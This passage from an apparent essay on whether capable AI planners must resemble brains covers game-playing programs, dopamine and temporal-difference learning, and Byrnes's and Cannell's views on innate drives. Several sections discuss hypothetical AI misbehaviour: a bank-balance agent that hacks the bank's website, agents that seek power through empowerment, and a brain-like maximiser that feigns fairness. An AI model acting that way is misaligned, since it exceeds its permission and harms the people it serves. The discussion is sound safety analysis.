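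*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results for AlphaZero. The program trained on chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won the match when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which suggests that, in this comparison, learning which moves to examine mattered far more than raw speed.

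### MuZero learns what follows from a move

AlphaZero still needs the rules to work out what position each move leads to. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, learns a model to use in their place. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides this model into three functions. The first turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and which moves look good there. The program can then run a tree search entirely on hidden states.

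The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search selects, so its hidden states need not resemble a chessboard. It can leave out any detail on an Atari screen that never affects the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that search produces better targets for training, and that training improves the next search.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari video games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score. It beat the previous best program, which had no world model, in 42 of the 57 games.

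Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much planning contributed to MuZero's performance. In Go, the trained program kept improving with more search time, up to 10 seconds a move, although its searches in training had taken about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero did well even when it just played the move its network proposed. The researchers suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari, and that the network had already learned the benefits of search during training.

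A version of the agent trained on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, without the search or the learned model learned much more slowly and ended with a far lower score. So planning can matter a lot for training a skilled agent and much less for running it afterwards.

### DreamerV3 plans in training and acts from habit

DreamerV3 doesn't search at all when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three networks: a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates their value. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, a method called actor-critic learning.

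During training, the program takes a situation from the agent's real experience and simulates the next 16 steps in the world model. It adds the predicted rewards for those steps to the critic's estimate of later rewards. The actor then becomes more likely to choose actions that led to a higher total than the critic had estimated. The critic improves by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the next estimate. This method has a counterpart in research on animal brains.

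In the real environment, DreamerV3 takes whatever action the actor proposes, "without lookahead". It is therefore not an explicit maximiser, as defined here, when it acts. It calculates future rewards during training, which produces something like the card on the door in the umbrella example, but covering a huge number of situations.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to video games, and beat specialised programs across them. An earlier paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that DreamerV3 also outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation.

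DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. It was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or lessons of increasing difficulty. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found one within 100 million steps, though they used a setting that made blocks easier to break because the program had difficulty holding a key down. Scientific American (2025) reports that the program took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on a modified version, notes that the original program completes the task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short.

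DreamerV3 multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $0.997^n$. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. The agent can still reach a diamond because it gets rewards for 12 items along the way, so the designers did much of the long-range planning when they chose those items. A program that had to deliver water until 2060 would need to discount future rewards far less or have a list of milestones covering decades.

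Another experiment supports the idea that knowledge and goals can be separate. Hafner and colleagues switched off different training signals for the world model's internal representations and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards and values. An agent that learns mostly by predicting what it will observe should be able to use much of that knowledge for a different goal.

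### Later programs

The next version, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without playing the game itself during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to do better than them by practising inside its world model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it obtained a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%.

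That is impressive for a program that had never played the real game, but a fixed sequence of tasks guided it towards the diamond. The training also penalised it for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Millidge suggests this kind of restraint for planners with imperfect utility functions, and it makes the program less of a pure maximiser.

Some newer designs search again at the moment of decision. In the approach that *LaLa-World* (2026) follows, the program receives a picture of the goal rather than a reward. It samples possible sequences of actions, uses a learned world model to predict where they lead, and improves them until the prediction is close to the picture. This is a planner with a replaceable goal, much like the one in Millidge's sketch, but it can only pursue goals that a picture can show. A photograph could specify that a reservoir should be full,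 for example, but not that its water should be safe to drink.

### Why none of them could run the water company

The training methods are more general than the programs they produce. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Some later systems are broader. TD-MPC2, for example, uses one model for 80 control tasks, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). But these tasks all involve moving simulated bodies, and several features of such worlds make planning much easier than it would be for a company.

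Programs can practise games quickly. MuZero's Atari result took 20 billion frames of play, more than ten years at normal speed, but only 12 hours of training. A company can't start again after a bankruptcy the way a game can after a disaster. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) makes the same point about real environments, which often lack both easy resets and accurate simulators.

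A learned world model could provide some of the practice, but its errors build up. Suppose, very roughly, that each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and that one wrong step ruins the forecast. The forecast is then right 85% of the time after 16 steps, but only about once in 23,000 times after 1,000 steps. *World Models* describes this build-up as a persistent limitation. Dreamer 4's model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, so it can also lose track of things that appeared earlier.

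These worlds also have a goal that a computer can easily check, such as a win at chess or the score on an Atari screen, so none of the five programs needs a utility oracle. Zhu's general formula for an agent that works across many environments takes the reward function as given, and Zhu adds in a footnote that designing one is an important problem in itself.

Finally, the designers fix the set of actions in advance, and nobody can list every large action a company might take, such as suing a supplier or opening a second plant. A fixed set of keystrokes and mouse movements could cover most of the company's work, since a human manager could do that much with a keyboard and a mouse. Dreamer 4 controls 23 keys and buttons and 121 mouse movements, which gives about a billion combinations at every step. But a single email takes 500 keystrokes, so a planner can't usefully search through them and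 has to compare the larger actions instead.

### What the move towards learning suggests

These programs strongly support part of the intuition. They show that a machine without drives or emotions can compare predicted futures, choose the best, and beat every human at difficult games. Deep Blue, for example, chose its chess moves without any feelings.

These programs give much weaker support to the claim that the same design would work in an open-ended setting. Researchers chose games partly because games have clear rules and scores, so success there doesn't show how well planners do without them. The main obstacle is getting a world model and a measure of success that remain accurate while the planner relies on them. The size of the search is a lesser obstacle, since AlphaZero plays Go superbly despite the game's enormous number of possible positions.

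Designers replaced the hand-written parts in an order that fits this diagnosis. AlphaZero learned its evaluation, and MuZero also learned its world model, so the method could work without being given the rules. DreamerV3 then dropped the search at decision time. If this trend extended to the water company, its program would probably learn nearly everything and act largely from habit, which is quite different from combining a utility function with a planner.

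But these five programs were picked from a long history and had different tasks and budgets, so comparing them isn't an experiment. The planners that *LaLa-World* describes have also brought search back. Deep Blue's hand-written parts were good enough to beat the world champion, even if learned parts later did better. MuZero's tests are stronger evidence because they vary a single program, and they suggest that search still helps in training even where it adds little to the finished player.

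The trend counts against engineers being able to write a capable maximiser by hand for a complicated world. It counts against building one without brain-like mechanisms only if "brain-like" refers to learning, and even then the resemblance is loose. AlphaZero learned chess by copying the results of its own tree searches over millions of games, which is very different from how a rat learns a maze. The later programs became more general without acquiring emotions or a body to look after.

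None of these programs learned its own goals, either. MuZero and DreamerV3 learn to predict their rewards, but people or the rules of the game determine what earns a reward. If Millidge is right that an agent in the open world must also learn its utility function, these programs do not yet address the hardest part of the problem.

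## Reward learning, innate drives and emotion in the brain

An animal's genome, rather than a programmer, makes some things rewarding or aversive, and learning attaches value to whatever tends to lead to them. Some researchers think a capable machine would also need part of this machinery. The candidates are the brain's way of learning from reward, its innate drives, and emotion.

### The temporal-difference error

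DreamerV3's critic learns by correcting each estimate of future reward in the light of the next one. The temporal-difference error tells it how far to correct:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation a moment ago, $s'$ is the situation now, and $r$ is any reward that arrived in between. $V$ is the learner's estimate of future reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turned out better than $V(s)$ predicted and negative if they turned out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to $V(s)$.

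Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a second later a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Assume that $\gamma$ is 1, that the learner corrects its prediction by half the error each time, and that the monkey expects nothing before the light comes on.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
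| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A later trial with no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At first the juice surprises the monkey. Once the monkey has learned that the light predicts juice, the surprise comes at the light instead. If a sound always came shortly before the light, the prediction error would move back to the sound. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains the principle: if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the earlier situations were undervalued. A learner can therefore connect events that are far apart in time without waiting for the final reward.

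The formula also explains an odd result in animal learning called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food. The rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food, so the error is zero.

### Dopamine neurons and what they signal

Sutton and Barto introduced temporal-difference methods in the early 1980s, inspired by data on how animals learn predictions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that certain cells in the midbrain signal the prediction error that these methods use. The cells release dopamine, a chemical that researchers had already linked to reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with these cells, and often prefer this to food or sex.

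In one experiment, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come. Nothing else had happened in the second or more since the light came on, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. The two bursts and the dip match the errors of 1, 1 and −1 in the table.

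Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They fired for a small piece of apple much as they did for juice, but puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth didn't produce the same bursts.

These recordings show only that the firing matches the formula. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes later experiments that tested whether the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored. Inhibiting the neurons had the opposite effect, as if the outcome had been worse than expected.

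Other researchers have found the basic pattern in several species, using different tasks and recording methods. Some details also fit more recent versions of the algorithm. For example, dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) connects this variation with an efficient kind of temporal-difference learning that represents a whole distribution of possible rewards.

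But the original account was too simple. Many dopamine neurons send signals that do not resemble a reward error, and the error signal is clearest in neurons that project from one part of the midbrain to the ventral striatum. Even there, researchers found in 2013 that dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the classic formula predicts no error. A modified formula can account for this, but neuroscientists still dispute what the rise means. It is also unclear how the brain tracks the delay between a cue and a reward, according to *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (2024).

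Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine signals mostly fit the simple model in tasks that it can solve, and that the model's limits appear when animals do something more complicated. Animals also learn a lot without any reward, such as the layout of a place they have explored freely. DreamerV3's world model learns mostly without reward too.

An agent without temporal-difference learning could still learn from final results, as AlphaZero does, but AlphaZero can play millions of games to the end. The water company has only one history, which lasts until 2060. If the program couldn't revise its estimate of a half-finished well until then, it would learn too late to act on the result. It must either learn from its own later estimates or have enough computing power to work everything out afresh, as AIXI does. So there is a good case that a practical agent needs something that does the job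 of temporal-difference learning. This isn't much of an obstacle for the builder, since engineers already use the method on ordinary chips.

### A large learner and a small source of reward

The formula takes the reward $r$ as given, but something in the monkey's brain has to treat juice as good. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes an explanation in *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

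Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which doesn't. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the genome specifies particular reactions. When an animal is undernourished, for instance, this subsystem produces hunger, begins to reward the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility.

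It also supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel and a human have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's brainstem rewards high social status.

Mice run from a dark blob expanding in their upper field of view, because it is often a bird. The genome can't connect this reaction to the mouse's learned concept of a bird, because the visual cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which neurons will end up representing birds. This is very similar to the problem Millidge raises about the paperclipper, whose designer has to write a utility function that refers to a concept the agent hasn't learned yet.

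Evolution worked around the problem by giving the steering subsystem its own senses. These are crude. For example, the apparent face detector in the human brainstem actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and neuroscience, suggests how the brain could use a crude detector to find a more accurate, learned concept. The detector tends to fire at the same times as the neurons that represent the concept, so the brain can use the correlation to find those neurons and attach the innate reaction to them. Cannell calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching". His example is sexual attraction, which might start from simple detectors of human shape and symmetry.

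An engineer could try something similar with the water program by using a flow meter during training to locate the program's learned concept of water. But if the program often saw meters turn without water passing through, the method might attach the goal to meters instead.

Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs. This fits the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large learning subsystem, though it is only a correlation across species. His division of the brain into two subsystems resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a new, intelligent brain on top of a primitive one. Byrnes rejects that history and argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*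 praises his account as a remarkable synthesis, but its author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training objectives. Byrnes presents his detailed theory of motivation as his own belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

### Why Byrnes calls this actor-critic learning

Byrnes thinks the brain has an actor, a critic and a world model, as DreamerV3 does, and uses them for thoughts as well as movements. The cortex is both actor and world model. It produces a thought, such as a plan to go to the gym, and the striatum, as the critic, estimates how good it is. The steering subsystem can accept this estimate or overrule it. If the final value is good, the thought persists and can control the muscles. If it is bad, the brain replaces the thought with another, perhaps a plan to go to a café.

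The process is model-based because the brain can predict what follows from a plan before carrying it out. It is reinforcement learning because experience changes which thoughts seem good. A child who has touched a hot stove will think of touching it again as bad and use what he knows about stoves to avoid it.

The critic in Byrnes's model estimates a single total and also predicts specific things, such as a salty taste, which the steering subsystem can combine with information about the state of the body. An animal that has learned to dislike a very salty drink can therefore want it as soon as it runs short of salt, without first learning that the drink's value has changed. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes says a machine built like this would differ from any known algorithm, but would share many safety-relevant features with actor-critic, model-based reinforcement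 learning.

Like an explicit maximiser, a brain that works this way compares imagined futures by their estimated value. But it compares only the few plans that come to mind, its estimates change with experience and the body's needs, and it has no fixed utility function.

### Which drives does a capable agent need?

Byrnes sorts what a steering subsystem could contain into three groups. The first is whatever general intelligence requires, the second is everything else that humans have, and the third is anything a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

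Byrnes thinks the first group is small. It probably includes curiosity, because a learner that starts with no knowledge can't yet work out that exploring will be useful. AIXI can do without a curiosity drive only because it can calculate the benefits of exploring from the start. Once a machine knows enough about the world, he expects it to seek information as a means to its other goals, so its designers could probably switch the drive off.

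Byrnes also suspects that curiosity needs some direction. A curious program might spend forever looking for deeper patterns in clouds and never learn about people or technology. Human babies seem to have innate mechanisms that draw their attention to faces and speech, and a machine might need something similar early in its training. He isn't sure about this, but a modern program could easily have such a drive, since it takes only a classifier that recognises human language.

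Byrnes puts social instincts such as sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness in the second group, mainly on the evidence of people who lack some of them. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and other people and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions SM, a patient who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions, but still has general intelligence.

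These cases are good evidence that an agent can be capable without ordinary empathy, but weaker evidence that it could do without social drives altogether. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have some social instincts, because they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also feel hunger and pain, and they grew up with people who taught them things. A person who lacks one drive still has the others, so no number of such cases can show what would happen if every human drive were missing at once.

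### The dispute with Cannell

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes argues that humans have many specific innate drives. Cannell thinks there are fewer, and that most of what people want comes from curiosity and empowerment.

Empowerment means, roughly, having many options in the future. Cannell describes it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world, which is a measure of how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens. In its standard form, the empowerment of a situation $s$ is

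$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the state that results, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. If a robot stands in front of four open doors that lead to four different rooms, its choice can make a difference of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If someone locks all four doors, every choice leaves it where it is, and its empowerment is 0. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore tend to collect keys, and, in a human society, money and allies.

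Byrnes and Cannell disagree, for example, about why people like pictures of landscapes. Some evolutionary psychologists say that humans have an innate preference for places where their ancestors could live well, with water and scattered trees. Byrnes thinks a version of this is probably true, because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it can learn from its mistake. A simple visual test that made good habitats pleasant to look at would therefore be very useful. Cannell thinks that people look at what gives them information, and that this explains nearly all of human aesthetics apart from sexual attraction. Byrnes objects that someone who has had the same view of a river for three years learns almost nothing from it. Cannell answers that the light and the weather keep changing. Neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people will hang on their walls, so it is hard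 to settle the question by looking at what they choose.

The argument about social status matters more for a builder. Byrnes thinks humans have an innate drive for status, which evolved because status tends to bring power and so helps people survive and have children. He says infants couldn't calculate which actions will empower them. Even adults often gain power without understanding how. For example, a man who is quick to take revenge may deter others from cheating him, even though he acts out of anger.

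Cannell replies that a baby can learn from empowerment without understanding it, because a general learning signal rewards the baby for gaining control, whether over its own arm or its parents' beliefs. Children soon discover that what their parents think has a huge effect on their lives, so they learn to influence it and come to want status.

Cannell's theory is simpler, but it has to explain why people pursue revenge even when it ruins their prospects. He accepts that anger is innate and says that planning under its influence produces revenge, which brings his view somewhat closer to Byrnes's. Byrnes admits that a few innate reactions might account for most human social behaviour. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said this sounded reasonable.

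The number of human drives matters less for a machine than this argument might suggest. Byrnes thinks humans have hundreds, but that only a few are necessary for intelligence. Cannell also accepts that a powerful agent doesn't need the circuits for anger or empathy, though he thinks designers should want to include empathy. But both expect a machine that starts from scratch to learn very little without something like curiosity or empowerment, because rewards in the real world are too rare. The water program, for example, might go months before delivering its first litre.

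### Emotion and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis gives emotion a larger role. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. They often did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships. Damasio proposed that past experience links options with bodily feelings, such as a tightening of the gut. When a person later considers a similar option, the returning feeling, or the brain's simulation of it, steers them away from bad options before detailed reasoning begins. He proposed that the patients had lost these signals, which he called somatic markers.

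*Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to test such patients. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
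|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The players didn't know these figures or that the game would end after 100 cards. Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept preferring A and B, which pay more immediately but lose money over time.

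In 1997, Bechara and colleagues added a measure of sweating, which rises with emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients showed no such response. Some worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. The researchers concluded that unconscious emotional signals guide good decisions before conscious knowledge does.

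Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this conclusion in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004). Players in the earlier study had answered fairly general questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland asked detailed ones, such as how good each deck was and what result the player expected from it. When players chose well, they could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices. Their sweating might therefore have resulted from what they knew, rather than being a separate source of guidance.

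Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might simply have been bad at reversing what they had learned. The bad decks look best at first, because deck B pays out eight times before its first penalty, so a player has to abandon an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by reordering the cards so that losses from the bad decks came early. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy people.

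Bechara and Damasio's group replied to Maia and McClelland that the hypothesis doesn't require people to be unaware of which decks are bad, and that patients who know this but still choose the bad decks are evidence for it. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as an account of humans, but the gambling task no longer gives strong evidence that bodily feelings are what the patients lack.

A simple program can also play the game well with a value estimate for each deck and no emotion or anything like a gut feeling. It could draw ten cards from each deck, record the average result, and then draw only from one of the decks with the highest average. If the penalties keep to the same pattern, it would break even on the first 40 cards and win an average of $25 a card on the other 60, finishing $1,500 ahead.

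Damasio's theory is more convincing about real decisions, which are harder than this game. A person who reasoned through every consequence of every option would never decide anything, so something has to discard most options quickly. AlphaZero's network does this for chess moves. An agent without any fast evaluation would be much less capable, but the evaluation can be a learned number, and nobody has shown that it has to involve a body or a feeling.

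### An agent that learns like a brain and wants only money

Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can figure things out and get things done as human adults and societies can. He calls an AGI "brain-like" if it has general intelligence because its algorithms share the relevant ingredients with the brain's. Its designers may have copied these ingredients or reinvented them, and it can run on ordinary chips. It doesn't need human motives, because designers can reward whatever they like.

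Byrnes thinks that practical AI designs will probably come to learn much as brains do, and that developers will then add the few drives that intelligence requires and a reward for whatever they want done. Nobody knows in detail how the brain produces sympathy or guilt, and developers don't need either to get a capable machine. Byrnes is sure that a typical machine-learning researcher asked to build a program that increases a bank balance would include the balance in the reward function. He thinks this reward would work for a while, until the program became clever enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website.

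This is a forecast about developers, and they might behave differently. But if Byrnes is right about which drives are necessary, the result is an agent that learns like a brain and has motives very close to those of the maximiser that AI safety researchers fear. It would understand honour and fairness well enough to answer questions about them, as a sociopath can, but would act on them only when doing so helped it get something else. Showing that capable machines must learn like brains therefore doesn't show that they will care about people.

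Cannell doubts that designers could choose the goal so freely. He thinks curiosity and empowerment would drive most of the behaviour of any machine powerful enough to matter, and that making it pursue paperclips reliably would be about as hard as making it pursue human welfare. He thinks most attempts would produce either a weak machine or one that simply sought power.

Even if the designers choose the reward well, such an agent differs from the water company's program as first described, which has a fixed objective in its code. In a brain-like version, the code would contain a reward for delivering water, and the program would learn its goals from its experience of that reward. Byrnes has no innate drive for money, but he likes having it because he has used it to get other things he likes. A program that has spent twenty years winning contracts in order to deliver water might similarly come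 to value contracts, and might keep bidding for them even when they no longer brought anyone water.

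## Whether practical designs converge on the brain's

Byrnes forecasts that practical AI will learn much as brains do. That forecast depends on how many kinds of design can learn to run a company with the computing power people have. If there is only one, anyone who builds the water program will end up using it, even if they know nothing about neuroscience, but if there are many, builders can choose among them.

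### A giant universe of minds, or one practical solution

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes two opposite schools of thought. The "Giant Universe" school thinks the range of possible AGI algorithms is vast, and that all the human minds that have ever existed occupy a tiny part of it. The "Unique Solution" school thinks there may be just one natural, practical way to learn, plan, reason and invent, in which case future AGI algorithms should resemble the brain's.

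Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, gives a well-known statement of the Giant Universe view. Humans all have the same brain architecture because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much. AI designs have no such constraint, so two of them might be less alike than a human and a petunia. Humans and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. The idea of a space of minds dates back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman on its structure, which Yampolskiy (2014) cites in *The Universe of Minds*. Yampolskiy treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

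Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different minds, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true.

This is a good warning against predicting what a machine will do by imagining oneself in its place, which is what Yudkowsky mainly wants to prevent. But it doesn't show that capable minds have nothing in common. Nearly all programs of a trillion bits do nothing useful. And a general claim can be true of infinitely many programs if something forces it to be. For example, there are infinitely many programs that sort a list by comparing two items at a time, and every one of them needs at least three comparisons to sort three items in the worst case. (In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very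 large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase. He compared shared molecules to Lego bricks, which people can use to build very different things.)

Byrnes reconciles the two schools by pointing out that one is about possible algorithms and the other about practical ones. Someone could in principle get an AGI by rerunning all of animal evolution in a computer, or by running AIXItl, but he considers both wildly impractical. In a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), stcredzero similarly distinguished all possible AIs from those that human civilisation could discover in the near future. The Giant Universe view is therefore good support for the claim that a maximiser unlike a brain is physically possible, but much weaker support for the claim that people could build one.

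Byrnes also distinguishes a learning algorithm, the procedure that changes a system based on experience, from the trained model that results. He leans towards the Unique Solution view of learning algorithms and the Giant Universe view of trained models. He thinks people could give the same brain-like algorithm a thousand different reward functions and get agents with a thousand wildly different sets of desires.

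The Unique Solution view is strongest if the brain's abilities come from a few general methods, because engineers could plausibly rediscover them. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus defend the opposite theory, that the brain is a collection of separately evolved abilities for language, physics, social life and so on. Engineers would be unlikely to arrive at the same collection by chance. Cannell thinks one powerful learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities. Byrnes agrees about the cortex, but not about the steering subsystem.

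One reason to agree with them about the cortex is that its regions for vision, language and movement look broadly alike. Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that they all repeat roughly the same arrangement of neurons. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody believes the regions are exactly the same.

### Methods that engineers and evolution both found

The best evidence for convergence would be a method that engineers invented and neuroscientists later found in the brain. Byrnes suggests three examples, though he says they are controversial: temporal-difference learning, self-supervised learning and feedback control. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts what it will sense next and learns from its mistakes. In feedback control, a system measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the gap, as a thermostat does.

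He also points out that several people more or less independently invented the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to split a signal into its frequencies. Evidently, different people working on the same problem sometimes arrive at the same solution.

Data on animal learning inspired temporal-difference methods, so their later match with dopamine neurons is impressive but not a pure coincidence. Feedback control may be a clearer case of independent discovery, but it is so simple that it shows little about how to run a company.

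A list of matches between engineered systems and the brain also leaves out the mismatches. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which nobody has found in an animal's brain. Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network to work out how much each connection contributed to them. Neurons don't seem to do this in any straightforward way.

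The success of neural networks is broader evidence for convergence. Cannell argues in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) that a "brain inspired research path" has produced all recent success in AI. But AI researchers took some of the main ideas from neuroscience, such as adjustable connections and representations spread over many units, so the presence of these ideas in both brains and machines doesn't show that the two arrived at them independently.

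This copying explains why researchers tried neural networks, but not why the networks beat so many hand-built systems. Their success suggests that the brain's general approach is a good one. It is weaker evidence that no other approach would work, partly because researchers have put far more money and computing power into networks since they took the lead. Large language models, which learn from a huge amount of human text, show that a successful network can get its experience very differently from an animal.

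A good alternative might exist that nobody has thought of yet. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes wonders why nobody had published it in 1962 or even 1922. He uses this example to argue that AGI might take longer than Cannell expects. The example also weakens the inference from "nobody has found another practical design" to "there isn't one".

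Byrnes still expects researchers who take other paths to fail or gradually move towards brain-like ones. He won't argue for this in public, because he thinks the details could be dangerous. The reasons he does give make some convergence plausible, especially on learning from prediction errors, but they don't show that a machine would have to copy the brain's learning algorithm closely.

### Cannell's argument from efficiency

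Cannell is more confident than Byrnes that practical designs will converge on the brain's, partly because he thinks brains are close to various theoretical limits on efficiency. If evolution has found a nearly perfect solution, an equally efficient machine might have to use the same one. Byrnes has no strong opinion on whether brains are that efficient, but he objects that a wildly different algorithm might approach the same limits.

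Sorting shows how this can happen. Any method that sorts 1,024 items by comparing two at a time needs at least about 8,770 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and repeatedly combines them, needs up to 9,217. Binary insertion, which adds one item at a time to a sorted list and finds its place by repeatedly halving the range where it could go, also needs up to 9,217. The two methods work quite differently, but both come within about 5% of the minimum.

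Cannell could reply that brains are efficient in several ways at once. Binary insertion sort uses about as many comparisons as merge sort, but it is much slower on long lists because it has to move many items to make room for each new one. Every additional limit rules out more designs, and perhaps only one does well under all of them.

This reply assumes that machines face the same limits as brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has to grow from a single cell. The water company could run its program in a data centre that uses thousands of times as much power, and copy the trained program to another building. It could also use a less efficient design, as long as it could afford it.

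Byrnes and Cannell both expect the first AGIs to run on ordinary chips. Byrnes thinks these machines may also use fast serial processors to run algorithms that brains can't, much as people use pocket calculators for sums they couldn't do unaided. So even someone in the Unique Solution camp can expect a practical design to include things that brains lack.

### Birds and aeroplanes

People who doubt that AI has to resemble the brain often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Aeroplanes also have no feathers or muscles, yet they fly faster and carry more than any bird, so engineers don't always have to copy an animal to outperform it.

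But aircraft designers did copy how birds turn. By 1900, engineers had understood the basics of lift and drag for almost a century, and engines were becoming light and powerful enough for flight. The main remaining problem was control. Many inventors thought they could steer an aircraft with a rudder, like a boat. The Wright brothers observed that birds change the shape of their wings to bank into a turn, and built an aircraft with wings that twisted. Later designers got the same effect with hinged flaps called ailerons.

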